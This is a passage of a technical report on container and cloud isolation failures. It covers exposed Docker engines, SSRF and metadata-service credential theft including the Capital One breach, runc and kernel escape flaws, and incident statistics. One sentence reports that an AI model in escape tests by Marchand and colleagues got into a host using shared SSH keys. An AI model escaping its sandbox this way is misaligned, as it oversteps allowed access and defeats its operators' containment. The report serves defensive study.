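Published scans have found only a few hundred open Docker engines at a time. The earliest figures below come from the security company Imperva, reported in Packet Storm's *Exposed Docker hosts can be exploited for cryptojacking attacks*, and from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* gives a count for July 2022. The newest figure comes from Criminal IP, a vendor that runs a search engine for exposed devices, and apparently dates from 2025.

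| Scan | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2019 | 400 accessible, out of 3,822 found |
| Unit 42 | Late 2019 | About 500 to 750 without authentication, out of 5,000 found |
| Spahn and colleagues | By early 2022 | 580 confirmed open |
| Shadowserver | July 2022 | 551 accessible |
| Criminal IP | Apparently 2025 | 485 exposed ports a month, on average |

CrowdStrike called the supply of exposed Docker systems "vast and easy", but these counts support only "easy". Many of the machines were also badly out of date. Shadowserver flagged 290 of the 551 engines it found as built before the fix for a serious escape flaw published in 2019, though an intruder who already controlled the engine wouldn't have needed that flaw.

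The true number could be higher or lower. Scans of the usual ports miss engines listening on other ports and engines reachable only from inside a company's network. Carbonato looks for the latter by scanning neighbouring networks every five minutes. A single scan also misses engines exposed for only a few hours, and malware like the kind Gilvarg describes closes the port on hosts it captures, which hides them from later scans. Some of the open engines may be honeypots. ELLIO alone has hundreds of honeypot endpoints, about as many as the total number of open engines the scans found.

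Counts of Kubernetes interfaces vary much more, depending on how researchers define "exposed". Shadowserver could reach 381,654 of 454,729 API servers "at least to some degree", according to TechRadar's *Nearly half a million Kubernetes servers left open to the Internet*. Spahn and colleagues cite this scan as finding over 380,000 servers without any access controls, but a server can respond to an initial request from an unknown client and still reject its commands. Their own check confirmed only 612 open API servers.

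The same check found 17,031 open kubelets, many of them exposed through the read-only port. An outsider can't start a container through that port but can read the settings of containers already running. In the replies from kubelets and API servers, the researchers counted 52,631 settings that appeared to contain credentials or related information, including private encryption keys and tokens for Amazon's cloud.

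## Metadata services and credentials within the workload's reach

An intruder who takes over a program on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials without leaving the container or virtual machine. Some are in files or settings where the operator put them. Others come from the metadata service, which programs on the machine can query for information about it and often for temporary credentials. The intruder can use these credentials to read data or start new machines through the cloud provider's interfaces, and so may have no reason to attack the host.

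### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

Suppose the Python service runs on a virtual machine rented from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and saves its results in S3, Amazon's file storage. S3 has to check that each request is authorized. The operator could write a permanent key into the service's settings, but permanent keys leak easily and are tedious to replace. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* presents the metadata service as the solution, because it supplies temporary credentials that change frequently and removes the need to copy keys onto the machine.

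The operator creates a role, a named set of permissions such as writing files to one results folder, and attaches it to the machine. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role and renews them before they expire. When a program needs S3, it gets the current credentials from the metadata service and signs its request with them. S3 checks the signature and the role's permissions, then accepts or refuses the request.

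The metadata service can identify which machine sent a request but not which program, so any process on the machine can query it. A container on Docker's ordinary bridge network often can too, because its traffic passes through the host. Datadog warned in its 2024 cloud study that, by default, an attacker who compromised a single Kubernetes pod could steal the credentials of the machine running it. Such machines often run dozens of applications, and one role may carry the permissions they all need.

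A hostile script in the Python service could request the credentials and send them to its author, which would be an isolation failure but not an escape. Cloud interfaces are reachable from the internet, so the author could use the credentials from any computer until they expired.

### Server-side request forgery

An outsider can sometimes get the same credentials without running any code on the machine. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the outsider makes a server send a request for them. For example, a website might let users choose a profile picture by entering its web address, which the server then fetches and displays. If a user enters the address of the metadata service, which the server can reach but the user can't, a server that doesn't check the address will fetch the credentials and display them.

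The weakness also appears in tools built for AI models. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools, and found one that would fetch any address it was given. A request to the metadata address took 11.9 seconds, while requests to addresses that lead nowhere took 0.3 seconds. The study treats this delay as confirmation that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, cloud credentials. The delay suggests that something different happened at that address, but it doesn't show that the machine had a role or that the service returned credentials.

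### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder used SSRF against Capital One, an American bank, and copied the data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site. The intruder, Paige Thompson, had worked on S3 as an Amazon engineer. She used a script to scan millions of AWS addresses for weaknesses, according to Judge Forrest's opinion in *USA v. Thompson* (2025), an appeals court ruling on her sentence.

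At Capital One she found a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests before they reach a website. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025) says she used SSRF through the firewall to query the metadata service of the machine it ran on. The cause was probably a misconfiguration. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) refers to "misconfigured servers", and Capital One also blamed its configuration, but Wiz's *Capital One breach* describes a vulnerability in ModSecurity, the firewall software.

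The metadata service returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role. The role's name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall), according to the criminal complaint quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*. In the scheme of five causes, this is an exposed credential, and an insecure default contributed to it. At the time, AWS's metadata service answered any simple request from the machine unless the operator blocked the service's address.

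The role had far more access than a firewall needs. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reports that it could list and read the files in any of the bank's buckets, which are S3's top-level folders. This second misconfiguration let Thompson use the stolen firewall identity to steal credit applications en masse. CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker* reports that a file she left online held three commands and a list of more than 700 folders or buckets. She downloaded nearly 30 GB.

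Encryption might not have protected the files. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* points out that if a stolen role includes permission to decrypt, the intruder can ask the cloud provider to decrypt the data.

The Justice Department's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) dates the offence from about 12 March to about 17 July 2019. On 17 July Capital One received an email saying that its data was on the code-sharing site GitHub. Weak monitoring probably helped the intrusion go unnoticed for so long. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million the following year. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not assessed its risks properly before it began moving to the cloud in about 2015. It also found inadequate network controls, inadequate safeguards against data leaving the bank, and poor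 handling of alerts. According to the order, the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and the board had failed to hold managers to account for some of those the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Amazon's share of the responsibility

Later in 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon shared responsibility because AWS lacked the mandatory protections against SSRF that Google and Microsoft already had. According to CIO Dive's summary of their letter, Amazon had also been warned. One researcher gave a prominent demonstration of the attack in 2014, and another wrote to AWS about it in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those of its competitors.

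AWS had already told Wyden in August that SSRF "was not the primary factor". In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's chief security officer blamed the firewall's misconfiguration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". In response to the senators' request, an AWS spokesperson told Fox Business that the intruder already had enough access to use methods other than SSRF.

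Whether AWS was right depends on what the misconfigured firewall allowed Thompson to do. Protection against SSRF would probably have stopped her if she could only make the firewall relay simple requests, but it would have made no difference if she could run programs of her choice on the server, because she could then have requested the credentials directly. The indictment describes commands that the servers executed, which supports AWS, but lawyers may use "command" loosely for a relayed request, which is what the academic and press accounts describe. In either case, a role with only the permissions the firewall needed would have kept the credit applications out of her reach.

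### How permissions set the damage

Thompson's other victims show how much the damage depends on the role's permissions. Judge Forrest writes that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". She took data from at least 30 of them. Her method was broadly the same each time, but the result ranged from no known theft of data to the theft of 98 million Americans' records. The ruling doesn't explain every case in which she took nothing, and she may not have tried all the credentials. She also used stolen credentials to start new virtual machines at her victims' expense and mine cryptocurrency on them, which narrow storage permissions alone would not have prevented.

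Excess permissions remained common five years later. In 2024, Datadog found that 17.6% of virtual machines on AWS had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every bucket in the account, which is roughly the access Capital One's firewall had. Fewer than 1% had full administrator rights, but another 2.8% could acquire them, for example by creating a new user. On Google Cloud, a third of virtual machines had sensitive permissions through an account that Google attaches by default. This account let 13% of machines edit the project they ran in and another 20% read all the project's stored files.

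In Kubernetes, these permissions can turn one compromised pod into a compromise of the wider cloud account. The same edition reports that 10% of clusters on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service had machines with a dangerous role, and that 15% on Google's service had the equivalent. An operator can avoid sharing the machine's role by giving each application its own identity and blocking the pods' access to the machine's credentials.

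A role's power is also hard to judge from its name. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of a ready-made AWS policy for buying software from Amazon's marketplace. The policy lets its holder start a virtual machine and attach a more powerful role to it, so an intruder with this policy could become an administrator of the whole account.

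### What IMDSv2 changed

AWS released IMDSv2, the second version of its instance metadata service, in 2019. Under the original version, IMDSv1, a program could get credentials with a single GET request, the kind a browser uses to load a page. IMDSv2 requires the program to first send a PUT request to get a secret session token, then include that token in a header on each later request.

Most simple SSRF attacks fail at the first step because the attacker controls only the address that the server fetches, not the request type or headers. Frichette, who writes about cloud security, explains that the metadata service also rejects token requests that carry a header commonly added by proxies. A session lasts up to six hours, and AWS says its token works only on the machine where the session began.

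A further protection limits how far the reply containing the token can travel. Every network packet carries a counter, called the hop limit, that drops by one each time a device forwards the packet. A device discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. A reply with a hop limit of 1 reaches a program running directly on the machine but not one in a container on Docker's bridge network, because the host would have to forward it there.

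Some containers need the metadata service, so operators often raise the hop limit. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, the limit can be any value from 1 to 64, and a limit of 1 can cause problems for containers. AWS's Amazon Linux 2023 operating system requires session tokens by default but sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. These defaults protect against simple SSRF, but a hostile script in a container may still be able to obtain the machine's credentials. Even a limit of 1 doesn't keep out a container that shares the host's network namespace, because its traffic isn't forwarded.

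IMDSv2 doesn't stop code already running on the machine, which can complete both steps like any other program. Nor does it stop an SSRF flaw that lets an attacker choose the request type and headers. It also doesn't change the role's permissions. The session token works only on its own machine, but the role credentials obtained with it can work elsewhere.

A data perimeter can limit the use of stolen credentials from another computer, because its rules accept credentials only when the request comes from an expected account or network. Datadog's 2026 edition reports that 55% of organisations on AWS use one, up from 40% in 2025. This probably overstates how many are well protected, because Datadog counts an organisation if a suitable rule appears in any of its policies, even one that covers a single bucket. Only 2.3% set such rules through policies that restrict identities across many accounts.

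### From optional to default

A machine can accept both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2, and an attacker using SSRF will then use IMDSv1, so IMDSv2 protects the machine only if the operator requires session tokens. Few operators did so at first. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that 93% of virtual machines on AWS didn't require them. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* and the company's yearly studies give later figures.

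| Datadog study | Virtual machines on AWS that require session tokens |
|---|---|
| *State of AWS Security* | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About half |

The 2026 edition gives no rate. The samples include only Datadog customers, who pay for monitoring, so the rate among all AWS customers may be lower.

AWS made the safer setting more common in stages. In late 2022 it began letting system images require tokens automatically, and it turned this on for Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it added a setting that requires tokens on all future machines in a region, though the customer has to switch it on. Tafani-Dereeper reports that new machines in 2025 still often accepted both versions.

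Changes of this kind do little for machines that already exist. In the 2024 data, 42% of machines started in the previous two weeks required tokens, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Compatibility explained only part of the gap. Over the same two weeks, 70% of all machines had used only IMDSv2, so at least 38% could apparently have required it but didn't. However, a two-week period could miss a program that runs once a month.

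According to Datadog, Google Cloud and Azure have had comparable protection on by default. Both require a fixed header on every request to the metadata service, which blocks an outside attacker who controls only the request's address. Neither requires a session token, and a program inside the machine can send the header itself because the required text is public. Credentials stolen from Google's customers could still do harm because of the broad default permissions described above.

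### Kubernetes service-account tokens

Kubernetes has credentials separate from the cloud provider's. Each pod runs under a service account, an identity that lets it send requests to the Kubernetes API server. Kubernetes normally places a token for that account in a file inside the pod's containers, and any program that can read the file can use the token without making a metadata request.

Current versions of Kubernetes issue tokens that expire and that stop working when the pod is deleted. While the pod runs, a program in it can still use the token, and Kubernetes keeps replacing the token file with a fresh one. Most ordinary applications never contact the API server, so their operators could turn off the token file without affecting them.

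A stolen token gives an intruder the permissions of its service account. The default account can usually do very little on a cluster with normal access controls, but operators grant broader permissions to accounts for software that manages the cluster. A token that can read every stored secret exposes the passwords of other applications. One that can create pods may let an intruder take over the host through a privileged pod, unless the cluster has a policy that rejects such pods. Tight restrictions on the container that held the token do not prevent this.

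### Keys in environment variables and home directories

Many programs read passwords and keys from environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. A program normally passes its variables on to any program it launches. If the Python service keeps a cloud key in a variable and starts a stranger's script in the same container, the script will usually receive the key too. Tafani-Dereeper lists environment variables and the metadata service as places where intruders typically find a workload's credentials.

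A key in a variable is often permanent, and it then works until somebody revokes it. Temporary credentials from a metadata service expire, usually within hours, although an intruder who still controls the machine can request more. Permanent keys are also getting older. Datadog reports that the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. (These users are accounts with permanent keys, which can belong to programs as well as people.)

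Cloud providers sometimes create such keys without being asked. Microsoft Azure generates permanent keys for its AI services by default, and 97% of organisations using those services keep that default. Someone who steals a key can resell access to the service, and the key's owner pays for the use.

Developers also share their home directories with containers as an easy way to give a tool their usual settings. The directory may hold cloud credential files, cluster login details and private keys for SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer. A program in the container can copy the keys even if the directory is shared read-only. If the developer's own machine accepts one of the SSH keys, the program may be able to log in to the host. One AI model in the escape tests by Marchand and colleagues entered a host in a similar way.

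Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through the software packages developers install, already looks for cloud credential files and temporary credentials from the metadata service, according to Datadog's 2026 edition. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found hundreds of cloud credentials in data exposed by one Shai-Hulud campaign. The malware runs inside the victim's own software, so IMDSv2 does not stop it. It also steals secrets from build jobs.

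Sharing only the project folder removes most of this exposure. If a tool needs a cloud service, the operator can keep the key outside the container, in a proxy that adds it to approved requests. A hostile program could still misuse the requests the proxy approves, but it could not copy the key and keep using it after the container stops.

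## Escape vulnerabilities in container runtimes and the kernel

An intruder who finds no open socket, shared host directory or useful credential may still escape a container through a software flaw. The best-known escape flaws are in the runtime, the program that starts containers, or in the kernel that containers share with their host. Researchers have published working exploits for many of these flaws, but confirmed attacks using them are much rarer.

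### What a runtime does at start-up

When the operator of the Python service starts a container, the Docker engine calls containerd, which calls a smaller program named runc. Podman and many Kubernetes systems use runc too. Runc normally runs as root on the host because an ordinary account lacks the privileges for most of its tasks.

runc creates the container's namespaces, attaches the image's files and any shared directories, and sets the working directory. It also hides sensitive kernel files and applies the AppArmor or SELinux label. It then gives up its extra rights and replaces itself with the container's own program. It repeats some of these steps whenever someone starts another program in a running container.

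While setting up a container, runc handles files from the image when it still has the host's rights. Whoever made the image may have replaced an ordinary file with a symbolic link, which sends any program that opens it to a different file. A program inside the container that follows the link has only the container's rights, but runc may be able to change things on the host. An attacker can also exploit a race condition by swapping a file after runc has checked it and before runc uses it. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, an add-on that gives containers access to graphics processors, has had escape flaws at the same stage.

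### The runc flaw of 2019

On 11 February 2019, *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019) announced a flaw in all versions of runc, which Sarai helps maintain. The design relied on containers being unable to change the runc program on the host. But Linux gives every process a link to its own program file, and a hostile container could use that link to overwrite runc while runc was working inside it. The host would then run the attacker's version as root.

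The attacker needed root inside the container. Someone also had to start a container from the attacker's image, or run a command in a container that the attacker had already altered. In *A container-confinement breakout*, Edge (2019) notes that many people download images without checking them.

The fix makes runc copy itself into memory and seal the copy against changes, so the link no longer leads to the file on the host. One developer complained that this was a workaround. Sarai replied that it also protected against other attacks, and that the problem would not exist if everyone configured user namespaces correctly.

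Sarai had planned to publish exploit code a week after the announcement, but someone else posted an exploit first, so he released his after two days. Exploit code helps operators check that a patch works and gives intruders a ready-made tool, but its publication isn't evidence that anyone has attacked a real system.

### The claim that hackers used it on hundreds of hosts

Three weeks later, *Hundreds of Docker Hosts compromised in cryptojacking campaigns* (Paganini, 2019) reported that hackers had used the runc flaw to compromise hundreds of exposed Docker hosts. BleepingComputer, another news site, made the same claim that day, and GCVE (2019) recorded the BleepingComputer story as a sighting of the flaw being "exploited".

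The research that Paganini cites doesn't support this. Imperva's *Hundreds of Vulnerable Docker Hosts Exploited by Cryptocurrency Miners* reports that most of the roughly 400 hosts with accessible Docker interfaces were mining Monero. It says only that an attacker could combine the runc flaw with an exposed interface, and it doesn't describe anyone doing so. In its demonstration, Imperva reached a host's files by starting a container with a host folder attached, which requires no flaw.

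The compromises were probably real, but an open interface is enough to explain them. Paganini adds that only about a hundred of the exposed engines had the patched version. Many hosts were therefore vulnerable to the flaw, but this does not show that anyone exploited it. A researcher who relied on the GCVE entry would still count a probable misconfiguration as exploitation of a known vulnerability.

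### Leaky Vessels

*Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) describes four more escape flaws, which Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found in November 2023. One was in runc and three were in BuildKit, the tool Docker uses to build images.

The runc flaw CVE-2024-21626 involved a host directory that runc opened during set-up. runc closed its open files just before it started the container's program (Sarai, 2024, *runc*), but by then it had already set the container's working directory. A malicious image could choose the open host directory as its working directory, and its program would then start with access to the host's files.

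An attacker could exploit the runc flaw if someone ran a malicious image or built an image from a malicious Dockerfile. OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) adds that starting a new process in an existing container could also trigger it. runc 1.1.12 closes the files earlier and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

The BuildKit flaws affected machines that built images from untrusted instructions. Tenable's *CVE-2024-23652* describes a flaw in how BuildKit removes the empty files it creates as mount points. A malicious Dockerfile could make it remove a file from the host instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Container Escape* attributes a second flaw, CVE-2024-23651, to a race condition. Snyk's *Buildkit GRPC SecurityMode privilege check* describes the third, a faulty privilege check that let a build escape its container. BuildKit 0.12.5 fixed all three.

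The runc maintainers warned suppliers two weeks before the public announcement, and Google, AWS and Ubuntu all released updates on the day of the announcement. Orca Security's *Leaky Vessels Docker container vulnerabilities* reports that 60% of the organisations the company scanned still had the vulnerable runc, but that it had detected no active exploits.

Smith reports that Snyk checked Dockerfiles for widely used public images and found no sign of exploitation, though he warns that the search wasn't exhaustive. The search might have found tampering with a popular image, but not a malicious Dockerfile sent directly to a company's build service.

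### The three flaws of November 2025

Linux presents many kernel settings as files in the /proc directory, and some of them affect the whole host. One of these files names a program that the kernel runs with full rights on the host when another program crashes. runc therefore has to stop containers from writing to such files. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three ways around this protection.

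In the first, CVE-2025-31133, runc used a file supplied by the container without properly checking it. To hide a sensitive file, runc covers it with the container's null device, a special file that is always empty. An attacker could replace the null device with a link to a kernel setting, and runc would then make that setting writable. If the attacker deleted the null device instead, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered. CVE-2025-52565 was a similar mistake involving the container's console device.

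The third flaw, CVE-2025-52881, was in how runc applies a container's AppArmor or SELinux label, which it does by writing to a file in /proc. runc checked that the file was a genuine /proc file but not that it was the right one. An attacker could redirect the write so that the container started without its label, or so that runc changed a dangerous kernel setting.

The maintainers already knew this kind of attack was possible. They had fixed a simpler version in 2019 and discussed the remaining risk at conferences as "future work", but other researchers reported the flaw before the maintainers had finished a better fix. An attack before the November 2025 release would still have counted as a zero-day because no fix was available.

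All three attacks depend on how the container mounts files and directories, which an attacker could control through a malicious image or Dockerfile. The fix took more than 20 patches. The other runtimes youki and crun had similar flaws. LXC apparently did too, but its developers don't treat escapes from containers without a user namespace as security flaws, because they consider any such container fundamentally insecure.

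The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, considers the risk of container breakout through runc highest where untrusted images can get in and much lower for operators who run only vetted images (*runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025).

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, appears to have no record of a confirmed attack using a runc flaw. Its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have used against real systems. *Linux Foundation runc Vulnerabilities*, a listing from July 2026, includes 17 runc flaws since 2016, none of them in KEV.

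The conditions for exploiting these flaws may partly explain this. An attacker who persuades a victim to run a malicious image can already mine cryptocurrency in the container and steal any keys it holds. An attacker who controls the Docker engine can take over the host without exploiting a flaw. A runc exploit is most useful against services that run many customers' images on the same hosts.

### Settings that block the runc flaws

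Some operators were protected before they installed any update. The table shows what Sarai's announcements imply about each defence.

| Flaw | User namespace | Non-root user in the container | AppArmor and SELinux |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Blocks it | Blocks it, because the attack needs root in the container | Default AppArmor rules don't block it; SELinux does with some packages |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Limits the damage | Not listed as a defence | SELinux limits the damage |
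| CVE-2025-31133 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Docker's default AppArmor rules block it; SELinux doesn't |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Blocks it | Blocks it | SELinux should block it; default AppArmor rules don't |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Not listed as a defence | Not listed as a defence | Neither blocks it |

The main defence against CVE-2025-52881 is to run the runtime itself without root privileges, which stops most of the harmful writes. This flaw also weakens the defences against the other two 2025 flaws, because an attacker can use it to remove the label that AppArmor or SELinux relies on. CNCF recommends user namespaces and non-root users for all three flaws as a group, which could make operators overconfident about CVE-2025-52881.

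None of the announcements lists the system-call filter as a defence, probably because these flaws exploit operations that runc itself performs instead of relying on unusual system calls from the container. HackerNoon claims that Docker's default filter and access rules blocked a well-known escape flaw from 2019. If that flaw is CVE-2019-5736, the claim conflicts with Sarai's account.

Running as a non-root user would have blocked three of the five flaws. This is often a small change to the Dockerfile, but most of the company Dockerfiles examined in *Closing the Gap* don't include it.

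### Kernel flaws

Strangers who send scripts to the Python service can't choose its image or shared directories, so they normally couldn't use the 2025 runc flaws. They also couldn't use the 2019 flaw if the scripts didn't run as root. Kernel flaws are harder to avoid, because every script has to make system calls.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April, was one of the most serious kernel flaws of 2026. The kernel keeps recently used files in memory so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. Copy Fail let ordinary users change the in-memory copy of any file they could read, including programs that run as root. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026) traces the flaw to three kernel changes between 2011 and 2017, each harmless by itself.

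The whole machine shares these copies of files, so a change made in one container can affect a program outside it if both use the same file. Kaspersky warned that Docker and Kubernetes by default let containers use the affected kernel cryptography interface if the host had loaded it. Running a container as a non-root user doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack doesn't need root. A stricter seccomp system-call filter could have blocked the interface, because a program requests it with a plain number that seccomp can check.

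CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog within days but gave no details of the attacks. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026) describes limited exploitation, mostly by people testing the published exploit. Neither source shows that an attacker used the flaw to escape a container.

Dirty Frag, which became public in May 2026, combines two flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026). The host's settings affect which one an attacker can use. The first works only if the attacker can create a namespace, which Ubuntu prevents with AppArmor. The second doesn't need a namespace but depends on a kernel module that most Linux distributions leave out. Ubuntu loads that module by default, so an attacker could use the second flaw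 on Ubuntu and the first on many other systems.

A user namespace that the operator sets up for a container limits what the container's root user can do after an escape, but letting the container create new user namespaces exposes more kernel code to an attacker. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks this, but a Kubernetes container may run without a filter.

Granting a container an extra capability can also expose a kernel flaw. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes CVE-2026-72018, which an attacker can use only with system-wide NET_ADMIN rights. An ordinary Docker container lacks these rights, but some network tools have them. The article also quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year and concluded that containers are "no longer a security boundary".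 The total doesn't show how many of those flaws a restricted container could reach, and Depthfirst sells security products.

### When patches come too late

Prompt updates would have protected operators from some of the exploits published in 2026. On 5 February, kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-23111, a flaw in the kernel's packet-filtering code caused by a misplaced exclamation mark that reversed the result of a check. According to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*, Exodus Intelligence published a full exploit capable of escaping a container on 8 June.

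In September, exploit code for another kernel flaw appeared while Ubuntu 26.04 still had no patch, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). An operator who installed every update would have remained exposed, and running the container inside a virtual machine would have provided a useful second barrier.

Virtual machines can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the host's kernel that a researcher used to read host memory from inside live sandboxes run by the cloud company Vercel. According to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, the researcher, Paulos Yibelo, was taking part in a Vercel contest that offered up to $1 million for escapes.

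The flaw, which dated back to 2008, was in code that handles network packets from virtual machines. A malformed packet could make the kernel read or write memory outside the intended area, and each packet revealed about 32 bytes of host memory. The live test used this zero-day on a production system with the owner's permission. It was an isolation failure but not an escape, because Yibelo ran code on a host only in laboratory tests. Gerke reports that the cause was the kernel, not a misconfiguration at Vercel.

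### Attacks that leave few traces

Kernel flaws do appear in KEV. GCVE shows that CISA added CVE-2022-0185 in August 2024 and rates its exploitation as "active". *CISA Warns of Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Abinaya, 2026) reports another addition in August 2026, and *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports three more in September. A listing confirms that someone exploited the flaw, but the attacker may have started from an ordinary user account instead of a container.

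The lack of confirmed container escapes could also reflect poor detection. An intruder who becomes root on the host can delete logs. OVHcloud's *Copy.Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) warns that a disk examination may find nothing after a Copy Fail attack, because only memory changes. Kaspersky adds that the exploit uses legitimate system calls, which are hard to distinguish from normal activity. Snyk's tool for spotting Leaky Vessels attacks, *leaky vessels dynamic detector*, can't detect the runc attack once a container has started and may miss two of the BuildKit attacks. The tool also needs root access or privileged mode.

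An intruder's actions after an escape are often easier to detect than the escape itself. Miners use processor time, botnets scan other machines, and the use of stolen cloud keys can leave entries in the provider's logs. Security companies also collect and analyse malware, so they would probably have found a runc exploit by now if a criminal group routinely used one. A spy who escaped once and copied a few files could more easily go unnoticed.

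The Docker honeypots provide little evidence either way, because their attackers didn't need an exploit. A better test would be a vulnerable website in a tightly restricted container on an unpatched host, where an intruder would have to exploit a flaw to escape.

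## What incident counts say about causes

Software flaws were the most common way into organisations' systems in four published counts for 2025. Only two of the four also counted misconfiguration, and it accounted for about a fifth of cases in both, roughly half the share of software flaws. These counts can't establish what causes isolation failures, because they record how an intruder first got to run code or use an account (initial access), not how the intruder later got out of a container or virtual machine.

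### The counts for 2025

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers intrusions into systems that customers run on Google's cloud. In the second half of 2025, attackers entered through third-party software in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing credentials in 27.2%, misconfigurations in 21% and exposed interfaces in 4.9%. Google says the data covers only a subset of the activity it observed.

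Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) covers publicly documented cloud intrusions from February to December 2025. Attackers exploited a software flaw in 40% of them, used an exposed secret (a password, key or token) in 21% and used a misconfiguration in 19%. Another 13% began with the compromise of an end user and 7% with a compromised supplier or software package. Wiz doesn't state how many incidents it counted.

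Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the largest sample, with more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supply the cases. Exploited flaws account for 31% of initial access and credential abuse for 13%.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates targeted attacks for the organisations that hire it. Its *M-Trends 2026* reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the 2025 cases where investigators could identify the entry method. For cloud compromises, the figure was only 6%. The most common entry method in cloud compromises was voice phishing (23%), in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access.

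Google's report separately breaks down Mandiant's cloud cases for the second half of 2025, in which misconfiguration is more common than exploitation.

| Population | Software flaws | Credentials | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 21%, plus 4.9% for exposed interfaces |
| Wiz, public cloud incidents, February to December 2025 | 40% | 21% | 19% |
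| Verizon, data breaches, about a year to late 2025 | 31% | 13% | Left out |
| Mandiant, all targeted attacks, 2025 | 32% | 9% | No category |
| Mandiant, cloud compromises, 2025 | 6% | 16% | No category |
| Mandiant's cloud cases in Google Cloud's report, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% | 7% |

The 44.5% and 2% figures for software flaws come from the same Google report but cover different victims. The 44.5% figure covers programs that customers install on rented machines and Kubernetes clusters, where attackers can scan for unpatched software automatically. The 2% figure covers major cloud and online-software environments, where intruders wanted data in 73% of cases and could often get it by persuading an employee to hand over a login. The 44.5% figure is more relevant to containers because it covers the kind of system that runs them.

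### Whether a leaked key counts as a misconfiguration

In Wiz's data, exposed secrets and misconfigurations add up to 40%, the same share as exploited flaws. If exposed secrets, such as a key left in a public code repository, count as misconfigurations, then misconfiguration was as common a way in as software flaws, but otherwise it was only half as common. Wiz's figures for September to December 2024 show the same tie, with misconfigurations at 26%, exposed secrets at 9% and exploited flaws at 35%.

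The five-cause scheme keeps exposed credentials separate from misconfigurations, because correcting a repository's settings doesn't help if somebody has already copied the key.

Google's credential category is harder to classify because it combines weak credentials with missing ones. Under the scheme, a database that the operator left without a password is a misconfiguration, and a password that a supplier shipped and published is an insecure default. Misconfigurations and exposed interfaces make up 25.9% of Google's cases, and adding the whole credential category raises the total to 53.1%. The share that counts as misconfiguration under the scheme is therefore between 25.9% and 53.1%. The 44.5% for software falls within that range, so Google's data doesn't establish the ranking either.

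The same Mandiant case could count as stolen credentials in *M-Trends* and as misconfiguration in Google Cloud's report, because the two reports use different coding rules. *M-Trends* has no misconfiguration category, and it counts credentials harvested from an accidentally exposed database or code repository as stolen. Google Cloud's report classifies Mandiant's cases as misconfiguration when intruders retrieved credentials from badly secured interfaces or code repositories.

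*M-Trends* also counts an attack as an exploit only if it uses a flaw with a CVE number, which excludes commands sent to an open Docker engine.

Verizon's breakdown of initial access excludes breaches caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access, so it omits any misconfiguration that Verizon codes as an error. In a separate breakdown, "miscellaneous errors" make up 8% of all breaches, but that category also includes mistakes other than misconfiguration.

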